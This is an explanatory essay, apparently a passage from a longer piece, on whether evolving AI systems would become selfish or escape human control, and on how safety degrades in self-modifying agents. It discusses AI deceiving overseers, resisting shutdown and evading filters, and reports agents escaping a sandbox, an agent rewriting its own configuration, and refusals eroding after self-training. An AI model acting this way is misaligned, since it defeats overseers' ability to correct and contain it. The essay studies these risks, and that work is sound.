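Sotala's reply is more convincing, at least in a breeder scenario, because a breeder can keep one criterion indefinitely, which never happened in nature. Farmers who selected dogs for herding got dogs that are keen to herd. But some of those dogs also try to herd children or cars, because the farmers selected for behaviour around sheep, not for a wish to help farmers. A constant criterion makes a stable disposition more likely, but by Hubinger and colleagues' formula, selection still can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour in every test.

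An ecosystem scenario lacks that advantage. *Mimicking Evolution With Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as slowly aligning an agent's reward with fitness, while the agents' own evolution changes their surroundings and makes the two diverge again. If the agents also learn within their lifetimes, their goals can change faster than selection corrects them.

Continued selection provides some correction. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to bankruptcy, which removes firms whose internal targets no longer track profit. Selection is slow but acts on real results, and it limits how far a faster learning process inside the system can go wrong. This protection has two weaknesses for an AI designer. It works only after a bad goal has done enough damage to lower fitness, and it corrects goals towards fitness, so a goal that harms people without reducing the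 system's reproduction would remain.

A designer who doesn't want to rely on that can write the innate reward herself and let evolution search only for the architecture. This closes one of the two gaps, since she can read the reward and selection can't change it. She still doesn't know what an individual will learn to want from that reward, which is true of any trained system.

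## Would evolving AI become selfish or resist human control?

An evolving system can work against the people who run it without learning or wanting anything. If its parts copy themselves, the variants that leave the most copies become common, even if the designer wanted different ones. The ecologist Tom Ray demonstrated this around 1990 with Tierra, a simulation in which short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory.

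### Programs that lived off other programs

Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It had 80 instructions and did nothing except reproduce.

1. It searched for marks at its own beginning and end, and worked out its length from their positions.
2. It reserved a free block of memory of that length.
3. It ran a copying procedure that moved its instructions into the block one at a time.
4. It released the block, which became a new program with its own share of processor time.

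Tierra had no fitness function. Every program got turns on the processor, and when memory filled up, the system deleted some programs, starting with those that were old or had made many errors. Random bit flips introduced variation.

Ray had not written any parasites, but they soon appeared. A single flipped bit could produce one by turning the mark at the start of the ancestor's copying procedure into a second end mark. The mutant then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying procedure. These short programs could not reproduce alone. But Tierra programs searched the surrounding memory as well as their own when looking for a procedure, and they could run another program's code, though not overwrite it. The short programs therefore used a neighbour's copying procedure. Near a full-length host, they multiplied faster than the host because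 they had little more than half as many instructions to copy.

As parasites filled the memory, hosts became scarce and the parasites had trouble reproducing. Hosts that the parasites couldn't use then spread, followed by new parasites that could use them. Some hosts exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a host's copying procedure, the host's code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the host's. From then on, the parasite spent its processor time copying the host.

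*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes a later simulation in which parasites kept arising from replicators that had lost part of their program. The parasites still had other features of the replicators, so they could get past defences meant to tell relatives from strangers.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry lists deception and arms races among the other results of such digital evolution, and notes that these systems stay inside sandboxes. Tierra's programs used an imaginary processor's instructions, so they couldn't run on an ordinary computer outside the simulation. They also did no work for anyone. Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve when programs control their own copying, but most AI systems are copied because people find them useful.

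### What makes a program selfish?

Biologists would call a parasitic program of 45 instructions selfish because it gets copied at the expense of others, even though it has no awareness of its host or itself. In this sense, "selfish" describes how a trait affects copying and implies nothing about motives.

Writers on AI risk often call an AI selfish because of its effects, whether or not it intends them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an AI as behaving selfishly if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. The paper says the same of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret. This definition is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that replaces a bookkeeper. Under it, the claim that competition favours selfish AI is easier to defend but less alarming, because the claim covers ordinary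 automation as well as systems that resist being switched off.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich define selfishness more narrowly for advanced AI. They would call a system selfish to the extent that its own continued existence is an unconditional goal, regardless of what its designers want. They also distinguish selfish genes from selfish animals. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders into copying them by making the dog cute, but this adds nothing to the explanation that people like cute dogs, and the dog may be perfectly friendly. So even if some AI systems have traits that get them copied, it doesn't follow that they will treat people badly.

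### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition would produce selfish AI even if no developer wanted it. He begins by arguing that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The agents will differ in their goals and abilities, new versions will resemble older ones because developers customise what already works, and some versions will spread further than others. The agents don't have to reproduce themselves, because a company that imitates a rival's successful design also passes on its features.

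Competition between firms and between armies then affects which features spread. Suppose one firm tells its marketing agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more. If fines are rare or small, it will probably earn more, and other firms will copy it. Hendrycks expects similar pressures to favour agents that seem more useful than they are, and agents that are awkward to switch off because a company's operations depend on them.

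Animals sometimes help one another, mainly when they share genes or can expect a favour in return. Hendrycks thinks neither reason would protect people from AI that is far more capable than they are. It also would not be enough for some developers to build considerate agents, because less considerate agents could take over their markets. This evolution could be fast, since software can go through many generations in the time people need for one.

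He argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the shift from programs like Deep Blue, whose chess rules people could read, to neural networks that perform better but are harder to understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but a less transparent system isn't necessarily selfish, so the example supports only part of his argument.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 helps to show what the rest of the argument requires. If copies are faithful, then:

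change in the average of a trait = (covariance of the trait with the number of copies) / (average number of copies)

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose 50 of 100 agents resist being switched off, so they score 1 for this trait and the others score 0. If the resisters leave three copies each, because they are hard to remove, and the others leave one, the average is two copies and the covariance is 0.5. The share of resisters then rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 50% to 75%. But if customers avoid resisters, so that they leave 0.5 copies on average and the others leave 1.5, the covariance is −0.25 and the share falls to 25%.

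Both cases satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They differ in whether resistance leads to more copies or fewer, which depends largely on who does the copying.

### Selection by breeders

The main objection from Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich is that Hendrycks uses the word "selection" in two senses. His claim that AI evolves requires only Lewontin's minimal conditions, which cattle breeding also meets, but his claim that it will become selfish relies on what blind selection does in nature.

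They think the important difference is who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which ones breed, and they go feral if they escape and regain control over their own breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. People may put down a dog that attacks someone or keep it from breeding, so aggression lowers its fitness. Similarly, people decide which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

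Boudry and Friederich take from Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In animals, traits pass mostly from parents to offspring, and each generation differs only slightly from the last. But AI companies borrow ideas from one another and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, the people who choose among designs partly understand what they are choosing.

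They warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. An army could breed AI to kill, as people have bred dogs to fight. They claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeder wants, and that most buyers and regulators won't want a power-hungry product.

Competition might still push breeders into choosing dangerous systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became much safer in a competitive market, because passengers and regulators punish airlines for accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal costs contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They give nuclear power as another example. However, a plane crash is easy to see, and it hurts the people who buy tickets. Markets protect much less against harms that fall on people other than the customer, or that take years to notice.

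Boudry and Friederich also argue that an AI able to redesign itself would not face blind selection, because it would plan its own development. This may be true, but it offers little reassurance, because the AI rather than humans would then be the breeder. They accept that AI could lead to catastrophe in ways their argument does not cover. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selfish systems would probably emerge and could be very dangerous.

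### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues accept a similar distinction in their April 2026 article. Their breeder scenario corresponds to domestication, and their ecosystem scenario (Tierra is an example) corresponds to going feral. But they don't think breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals.

Their reason is that farmers have bred animals and plants for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect people's ability to control the organisms' reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, this selection will make AI systems both more capable and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

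Boudry replies that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation doesn't come with intelligence and would need either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example is weak evidence about agents because a chess program can act only on a board. If developers select an agent for finding and repairing software faults, it acquires skills that also work on the software that confines it. It can therefore become more able to escape without acquiring a drive to escape. Boudry's objection still counts against the claim that such an agent becomes more likely to escape, because that likelihood depends on how the agent tends to use its abilities.

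Müller and colleagues also say that AI doesn't need to be intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus is extremely simple, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. The virus evolved in an ecosystem, so the example supports their warning about uncontrolled evolution more than their warning about breeding.

In July 2026 the journal published a commentary by Boudry and a response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). *Reply to Boudry* adds that breeders will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare, catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is a risk but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. A hidden defect may spread further in software, though, because a company can run a million identical copies of one agent.

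### When anyone can be the breeder

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and pass it on, so no single breeder controls the copying. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selected its model for docility, later users might select altered versions for their ability to hold people's attention, attack computers or evade filters.

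Boudry answers that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding. Medieval crop varieties came from thousands of farmers who each kept the plants they preferred, without a central programme. He thinks the variety of human wishes makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type, just as breeders took dogs in many directions. If someone breeds an AI for cyberattacks, the harm comes from that person's intentions.

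He is right that this isn't blind selection, but control can fail without blind selection. People with different aims may also apply the same selection pressure. A spammer, a hobbyist and a share trader want different things from an agent, but none of them can keep using or copying a version that a platform has removed everywhere. Versions that are hard to remove will therefore tend to last in all three lineages, even if nobody chose them for that reason. The strength of this pressure depends on how often platforms try to remove agents, and neither side gives figures for that. The July 2026 reply doesn't discuss open-weight models again.

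### Deception with and without a stake

Breeders must also be able to tell which systems are safe. Müller and colleagues say that current models already undermine this through deceptive behaviour and hidden triggers, which are cues that make a model do things it doesn't do in ordinary tests. Boudry objects that they cite no source for this. He thinks language models mostly continue a story the way human writing suggests, so a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance.

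He says deception would count as Darwinian only if deceptive systems left more copies than honest ones over many generations. He thinks companies are instead selecting against deception, because they retrain models that deceive people.

Müller and colleagues reply that an agent that deceives people gains leverage over them, whether the deception evolved or came from training. That leverage could help the agent acquire further abilities, including the ability to make copies that vary and pass on their differences, and uncontrolled evolution could then begin.

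Boudry answers that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether it succeeds. By contrast, a moth whose wings imitate another species doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but the genes for the pattern spread when it fools a bird. *Instrumental succession* likewise objects to assuming that AI will behave like an organism, because AI was engineered by people, not shaped by evolution to reproduce. That is a fair point about most current systems, but it gives no reassurance about evolved AI.

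Ofria's test decided which of his Avida organisms survived, and they evolved to hide their copying speed from it even though they had no selfish aims. This matters because Boudry and Friederich suspect that arguments from deception are circular, since an AI would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them.

The Avida case also makes retraining less reassuring. Companies can select only against the deception they detect, so a fall in detected deception could mean that models are more honest or that their deception is harder to find. Unlike most AI models, though, Avida's organisms controlled their own copying. A company that keeps or rejects models after testing them could create a similar pressure, but only over repeated rounds in which the surviving models pass on their traits.

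### How near is uncontrolled evolution?

Müller and colleagues think current research is moving toward AI that evolves without control, though they don't claim that such AI already exists. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as one example, but Boudry points out that people still set its benchmarks. In their April article, they asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry found this overblown because the coronavirus behind the COVID-19 pandemic came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control.

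They reply that Boudry misread the comparison. They meant that before the pandemic, people already knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have restricted them with stricter rules. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route, and he expects it to be equally hard to predict which kinds of feral AI would cause trouble.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this is not yet a result of evolution but makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Copying alone doesn't make a system evolve. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation. To evolve, a self-copying agent would also need differences that its copies inherit, for example in the instructions or code around its language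 model.

A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* cites an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader calls this functional self-preservation. It is a serious containment failure, but agents can break out while pursuing a task even if they never evolved. The incident would have started an ecosystem only if the agents had left copies that kept running and passed on differences that affected how well they spread.

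In one essay, Boudry suggests that feral AI would take thousands of generations of blind selection to become dangerous, and in the other, millions of rounds. If an agent takes an hour to copy itself, a thousand generations take six weeks and a million take 114 years. Nobody has measured which figure is closer, and the answer would surely depend on the starting point. Another reader observes that feral dogs still have many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, so an AI that had been docile might remain so for a while.

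Given this uncertainty, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle. They think that when the range of expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst outcome in that range. Boudry objects that this ignores what people lose by delaying a technology. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them. But he allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues also support this ban, though the two sides disagree about how soon it will matter. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to apply until someone defines measurable thresholds.

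### A filter that misses some copies

Boudry himself thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that unless control over reproduction is perfect, selection will then most strongly favor traits that help a system escape that control. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics in this way.

A simple calculation tests how much follows from this. Suppose that self-copying agents double in number each round, and a filter then deletes 95% of ordinary copies but only 50% of a rare variant that partly evades it. Ordinary copies change by a factor of 2 × 0.05 each round, or 0.1, so they shrink tenfold. Evaders change by a factor of 2 × 0.5, or 1, so on average they hold steady. If there are a billion ordinary copies and a thousand evaders at the start, the numbers develop like this:

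| After round | Ordinary copies | Evaders | Evaders as a share of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

In six rounds, evaders go from one copy in a million to half of the population. The filter has selected for evasion, as warned. But the danger can fall even as the evaders' share rises quickly, because the filter has also removed 99.9998% of the copies and there are no more evaders than before.

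Whether the evaders survive depends on whether their number grows. If the filter deletes 60% of them, their number is multiplied by 0.8 each round. Their share still rises at first, but after 31 rounds an average of less than one is left from an initial thousand. If the filter deletes only 40%, the factor is 1.2, and a thousand evaders become a billion in 76 rounds. Containment must therefore keep the growth factor of every variant below one, which doesn't require detecting every copy.

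If agents double each round, a filter must delete more than half of each variant to shrink it. The threshold rises with the speed of copying. If every copy became ten each round, the filter would have to delete more than 90%, and if it became a hundred, more than 99%. A filter that works against slow copiers could therefore fail against fast ones, even if it deletes the same share of them.

The calculation so far assumes that no new variants appear. Suppose instead that one new copy in ten million has a mutation that raises its growth factor above one. A population of a billion ordinary copies makes about 1.1 billion new ones before the filter eliminates it, so about 110 of these variants appear, and some will almost certainly survive. If the filter starts when there are only 10,000 copies, the chance that even one variant appears is about one in 900. A filter is therefore much more likely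 to succeed if it starts early.

Evasion may also be easier for some systems than this suggests, because a language model that rewrites its own code doesn't depend on rare random mutations. Eiben and colleagues raised a similar concern about kill switches, which let human supervisors shut down an evolving population. The population might evolve a way around the switch that its designers had not imagined.

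Competition also affects the calculation, because evaders may have a growth factor below one while ordinary copies occupy most of the computers they could use, then rise above it once the filter has cleared those computers. Similarly, *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports a widespread view in agriculture that pesticides stay effective for longer if farmers try to contain pests rather than eradicate them. Its analysis of medical treatment finds that containment sometimes helps but sometimes fails sooner than the standard approach. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*, which treats the person managing an evolving population as a player who can anticipate its response, also notes that when a disease can't be cured, it may be better to aim for stability. For feral AI, containment would mean deliberately leaving some copies running, which would be acceptable only if those copies did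 little harm.

### Would an arms race stay balanced?

If a variant did get past every filter, Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, much as parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. Attackers and defenders have competed over computer viruses for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and he thinks docile AI could help hunt down feral AI.

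Some computer viruses alter their own code, but if most have no source of variation, as Boudry and Friederich say, then defenders have mainly fought programs that changed only when a person rewrote them. That experience is useful against human attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether defenders could contain software that adapts by itself.

The comparison with parasites is also limited. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies out with them, which tends to preserve some balance. Feral AI would similarly depend on people while they supplied its electricity and repaired its computers, but it could do great damage before it ran short of either. A system that could maintain its own machines would not be restrained by this dependence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI and people use the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually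 take some that people need to survive. The system would not need to be hostile or highly intelligent, but its copies would have to keep multiplying faster than people removed them.

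## Can a system that keeps evolving be shown to be safe?

Hunting down escaped copies is a last resort, so a developer would rather show in advance that a system will stay safe. She can test the version she plans to release if the program is fixed, but if it keeps evolving, she has to show that versions that don't exist yet will also be safe.

### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether an open-ended search can be constrained to produce safe results without losing the creativity that makes it worth running. They compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In the open society, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the controlled society, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The controlled society would probably progress slowly.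 The open one would move faster, but its scientists might also publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons.

The designer of an open-ended search has a similar problem because she influences the results only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare her to the regulator of an economy. She has an ideal objective, such as a beneficial general intelligence, but the explicit incentives she gives the search, such as "survive and reproduce", are only a guess about how to reach it. The agents that evolve then have incentives of their own, such as hunger. The ideal objective and the explicit incentives can differ widely in an open-ended search, whereas in ordinary training they nearly coincide, since someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy.

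Safety researchers usually want to keep an agent's incentives close to the designer's. Ecoffet and colleagues point out a drawback. Someone who cared only about maximising human reproduction would find love, justice and creativity wasteful, so much of what people value exists because human desires diverged from evolution's incentive to reproduce. A designer might therefore want her agents to diverge from their incentives too, but they could do so in a direction that people wouldn't like. Ecoffet and colleagues say a good outcome may be more likely if moral realism is true, meaning there are objective moral facts that capable agents could discover by reasoning. Philosophers still dispute moral realism, so a developer can't rely on it.

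The historical evidence is mixed. People turned wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and damaged the country's wildlife. These cases fit the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, since people controlled the breeding of the dogs and foxes, while the bees and toads spread in the wild.

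Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. Researchers could run a search for a fixed time, copy it into several runs with different random seeds, and see how far the runs diverge. If the runs produce similar results, the search may be predictable enough to steer. If the results differ widely, one safe run is little evidence that the next will be safe. Researchers could also train a controller that receives an exact description of the desired outcome and sets the search's incentives to produce it.

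Another proposal is a benchmark for "selective discovery", in which a search must find good solutions of specified kinds without ever finding good solutions of forbidden kinds. In a simpler version, the search would look for as many ways of moving a robot as possible without ever testing one that makes the robot hit a wall. This is difficult because an evolutionary search normally identifies bad candidates by testing them. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest moving POET's walkers into a more realistic simulator, as a cheap substitute for testing them in the real world.

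### Novel but learnable

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues defined a system as open-ended if its results are both novel and learnable to an observer who watches them and tries to predict the next ones.

Suppose the observer stops watching and predicts later results from what she has seen so far. The results are novel if, for any result, some later one is harder for her to predict. They are learnable if watching for longer would have improved her predictions. Learnability rules out television static, which stays unpredictable however long she watches.

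Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate the definition in symbols. With the times renamed for readability, it is:

Novelty: for all t < u, there is a v > u such that E[L(M_t, A_u)] < E[L(M_t, A_v)]

Learnability: for all t < u < v, E[L(M_t, A_v)] > E[L(M_u, A_v)]

A_u is the result at time u, M_t is the observer's model after seeing everything up to time t, and L is the model's error in predicting that result. E is the average over chance. The novelty condition applies one model to two results, while the learnability condition keeps the result fixed and applies two models to it.

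A simple counter satisfies both conditions. It starts at zero, and at each step a coin flip adds or subtracts one. The best forecast of any later value is the present value, and the average squared error of that forecast equals the number of steps ahead. At step 100, an observer's squared error averages 10 for step 110 and 100 for step 200, and it keeps growing for later steps, so the values are novel. If she watches until step 190, her average squared error for step 200 falls to 10, so the values are also learnable. The counter is therefore open-ended in this formal sense, even though it is harmless and hardly anyone would call it creative.

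### When a safety certificate expires

To get from novelty to danger, Sheth and colleagues add a harm function h, which gives every result a harm of zero or more, and a threshold ε for acceptable risk. The risk of a future result is its average harm, given what the observer knows at time t:

R_t(A_u) = E[h(A_u) | M_t]

Safety certification fails over time if one result passes the threshold and a later one exceeds it:

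there are times t < u < v such that R_t(A_u) ≤ ε and R_t(A_v) > ε

Suppose the counter sets the pressure in a tank, and the tank fails if the pressure strays more than 30 units from normal. The engineer accepts a 1% risk. Calculated at the start, the chance that the pressure is outside the limit at step 100 is about 0.2%, which is within the accepted risk. At step 400 it is about 12%, which is well above it.

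The coin flips are the same as before, and the danger comes entirely from the tank. If h is zero for every result, certification never fails, however novel the results are. Novelty therefore doesn't entail danger, but it does make today's forecasts less accurate the further ahead they reach, so a safety claim that depends on them covers only a limited period. Sheth and colleagues concede something similar about their parallel formula for alignment, which they say doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone because it also needs a notion of human values.

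Their formula also leaves out the most worrying case, a kind of harm that the observer's model doesn't include. Both risks in the formula depend on what the observer knows at time t, so an engineer who can calculate them already knows that her certificate doesn't extend to step 400. But if her model omits the harm, she will estimate a low risk for every step.

Learnability offers a way to renew the certificate. An engineer who finds the counter at zero at step 350 can be almost certain that the tank will be safe at step 400. But she needs time to check, and Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety all at once. They don't prove this, but they illustrate it with OpenClaw, a program that lets people run autonomous AI agents. OpenClaw reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and its registry of add-on skills grew to over 5,400.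 A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This shows that safety work fell behind, but it doesn't show that the delay was unavoidable.

In another reported incident, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's own configuration file. People took two weeks to notice that its behaviour had changed. A safety test run at installation would have been out of date after the first night.

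### Measured declines in an agent's safety

Formal arguments can't show how quickly safety declines in practice. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured this for agents that change themselves in four ways: retraining the language model, storing memories, acquiring tools, and rearranging their workflow (the sequence of steps in which they call the model). The paper uses "misevolution" for changes that go wrong in unintended ways.

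In a system called Absolute Zero, one model writes coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results through reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues tested four models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The decline was much steeper on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software. The smaller coding model refused 31.3% of them before training and 0.6% afterwards.

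The researchers found nothing harmful in the coding problems. They also trained the smaller coding model on only the correct solutions, using ordinary supervised learning. This lowered its share of safe answers on HarmBench from 70.5% to 52.25%, while the original method lowered it to 63.5%.

They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on increasingly difficult tasks that the system generates for it. On 140 risky tasks, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. For example, before training it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, but afterwards it did. The unsafe rate fell in only one of the ten task categories, tasks involving CAPTCHAs, where it dropped from 44.4% to 12.5%.

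**Memory.** A different system with almost the same name, SE-Agent, stored strategies from three rounds of work on 50 programming problems. Its language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, never changed. When the researchers added the strategies to its prompt, refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. But the researchers also told the agent in the prompt that it could use these strategies to complete its task, so the strategies themselves may not account for the whole drop in refusals. When the researchers added a note that the strategies were only for reference, refusals rose to 66.9%.

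In another memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand. Each of the 40 cases, set in a job such as customer service or medicine, gave the agent a record of three past successes and three failures that made a bad action look successful. Without memories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With them, in one run, a judging model marked 14 of 40 answers as unsafe for GPT-5 and 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. The experiment measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often such records arise.

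In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the record built up by itself. Unsafe answers stayed at a steady level until round 60, then rose abruptly. Shortly before the rise, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and had begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The simulated customers may have encouraged such behaviour, since one published prompt instructs a customer to give high scores only to a sales representative who lies.

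**Tools.** Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as a program that unpacks an archive. The second called for more caution. For example, the archive might contain a file path that leads outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. The researchers also hid malicious code in 371 copies of public software projects and asked models to turn them into tools. The best model refused 7.3% of them, and GPT-4o refused only one. When the models were told to check for safety first, the best model's refusal rate rose to 69%. Neither experiment measured how safely the agents behaved beforehand, so the results show a weakness that agents have from the start, not a decline over time.

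AFlow searches for better workflows by trying variants and keeping the ones that score well. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on programming exercises, starting from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. The winning workflow made three separate attempts and chose among them. Accuracy on the exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but on RedCode-Gen, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. In one example, the final step selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages pretending to do so, apparently because the first was more detailed.

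| Route | Measure | Before | After | Did it select among variants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute Zero, smaller coding model) | Refusals of malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% | No, self-training |
| Model (SEAgent) | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | No, self-training |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | No, stored experience |
| Tools (average of eight models) | Unsafe second tasks | Not measured | 65.5% | No, reuse of tools |
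| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | Yes |

### Was selection to blame?

Only the AFlow experiment involved evolution in the sense of selection among competing variants. AFlow scored variants only on programming success, so refusing fewer malicious requests did not lower a variant's score. This resembles Ackley and Littman's simulation, where the genes for useful goals drifted once selection no longer preserved them.

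But the experiment doesn't show that selection caused the decline. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of the first workflow and the winner, but not of the variants that lost, which might have been just as unsafe. They also gave the same model a growing memory instead of a new workflow, and its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, a drop of 34.4 percentage points compared with 30.7 for AFlow. However, AFlow increased successful attacks more.

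Safety can therefore decline sharply without selection. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow, so almost any later change meant to improve ability can weaken it. They cite earlier studies in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data chosen by people had a similar effect. Their results are a good reason to keep retesting agents that change themselves, but weak evidence that evolution is worse than other kinds of change.

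### Following a safety property through many versions

Shao and colleagues tracked two of their evolving systems over time. Absolute Zero models gradually gave fewer safe answers over 200 training steps, while the customer-service agent changed abruptly. A system that evolves for years needs similar records covering many more versions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to study how safety properties are preserved, weakened or restored as a system builds on its own changes.

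Some failures end with the task, while others last. Suppose two coding agents discover a trick that gets around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill and gets a high score, and a later model trains on the resulting work. Deleting the skill no longer removes the trick, because the later model has learned it too.

Gong and colleagues list six ways such risks appear, including drifting priorities, contaminated memories and inheritance by later systems. They also list five places where the risks can take hold, from memory and model weights to the procedure that produces future updates. The survey classifies risks and reports no experiments of its own, but the studies it cites support parts of this account. For example, some hidden triggers survive later safety training, and a model can pass on a trait through training data that never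 mentions it. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that such studies don't necessarily show risks accumulating over repeated rounds of self-improvement.

The survey is more useful as a guide to measurement. To find out whether an update preserved a safety property, a developer should test the old and new versions with the same evaluator. Suppose the old evaluator flagged 10% of version 1's actions as unsafe, and a new evaluator flags 6% of version 2's. If the new evaluator flags only 4% of version 1's actions, then version 2 is worse by the new evaluator's standard, and the apparent improvement came from using a more lenient evaluator.

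Gong and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of selection:

effect of selection = average risk of the accepted changes − average risk of all the proposed changes

In their example, one proposed change leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another 30% of the time, for an average of 20%. If the system always accepts the riskier change, selection raises the rate of harmful actions ten percentage points above that average. To apply this comparison to AFlow, researchers would have to keep the rejected workflows and test them for safety.

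It is harder to confirm that a property has been restored. Gong and colleagues propose removing the source of a problem, such as a false memory, while keeping everything the system has since built on it. The developer then tests for remaining effects, repairs them, lets the system continue to adapt, and checks whether the effects return. A good score straight after the repair isn't enough, because a skill or a successor model may still carry the fault.

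Changes that are safe on their own may also be unsafe together. For example, one update might let an agent read customer records and another might let it post to a public website, so the agent could then publish those records. Gong and colleagues list the effect of combining updates as an open problem.

### The case for bounded change

A developer can still test each new version before using it, keep some parts of the system fixed, and go back to an earlier version when a test fails, all without predicting every future version. Researchers found the declines in AFlow and SE-Agent by running the same test before and after the systems evolved. If someone had run those 160 requests after each of AFlow's 20 rounds, she could have rejected the unsafe workflows and kept an earlier one.

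Rollback can also solve the problem of expiring forecasts. If the engineer resets the counter to zero every 100 steps, the chance that the tank is outside its limit at any given step never rises above about 0.2%, however long the system runs. But the chance that it goes outside the limit at least once keeps growing, and reaches about 30% over 10,000 steps. The acceptable risk must therefore be set for the whole period of use rather than for one cycle.

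The reset counter is no longer open-ended, because forecasts of it stop getting worse. Ecoffet and colleagues describe this trade-off between creativity and control. But the engineer could instead fit a relief valve that keeps the pressure within the limit and let the counter vary freely, so that the counter's values would stay novel and the tank would still be safe.

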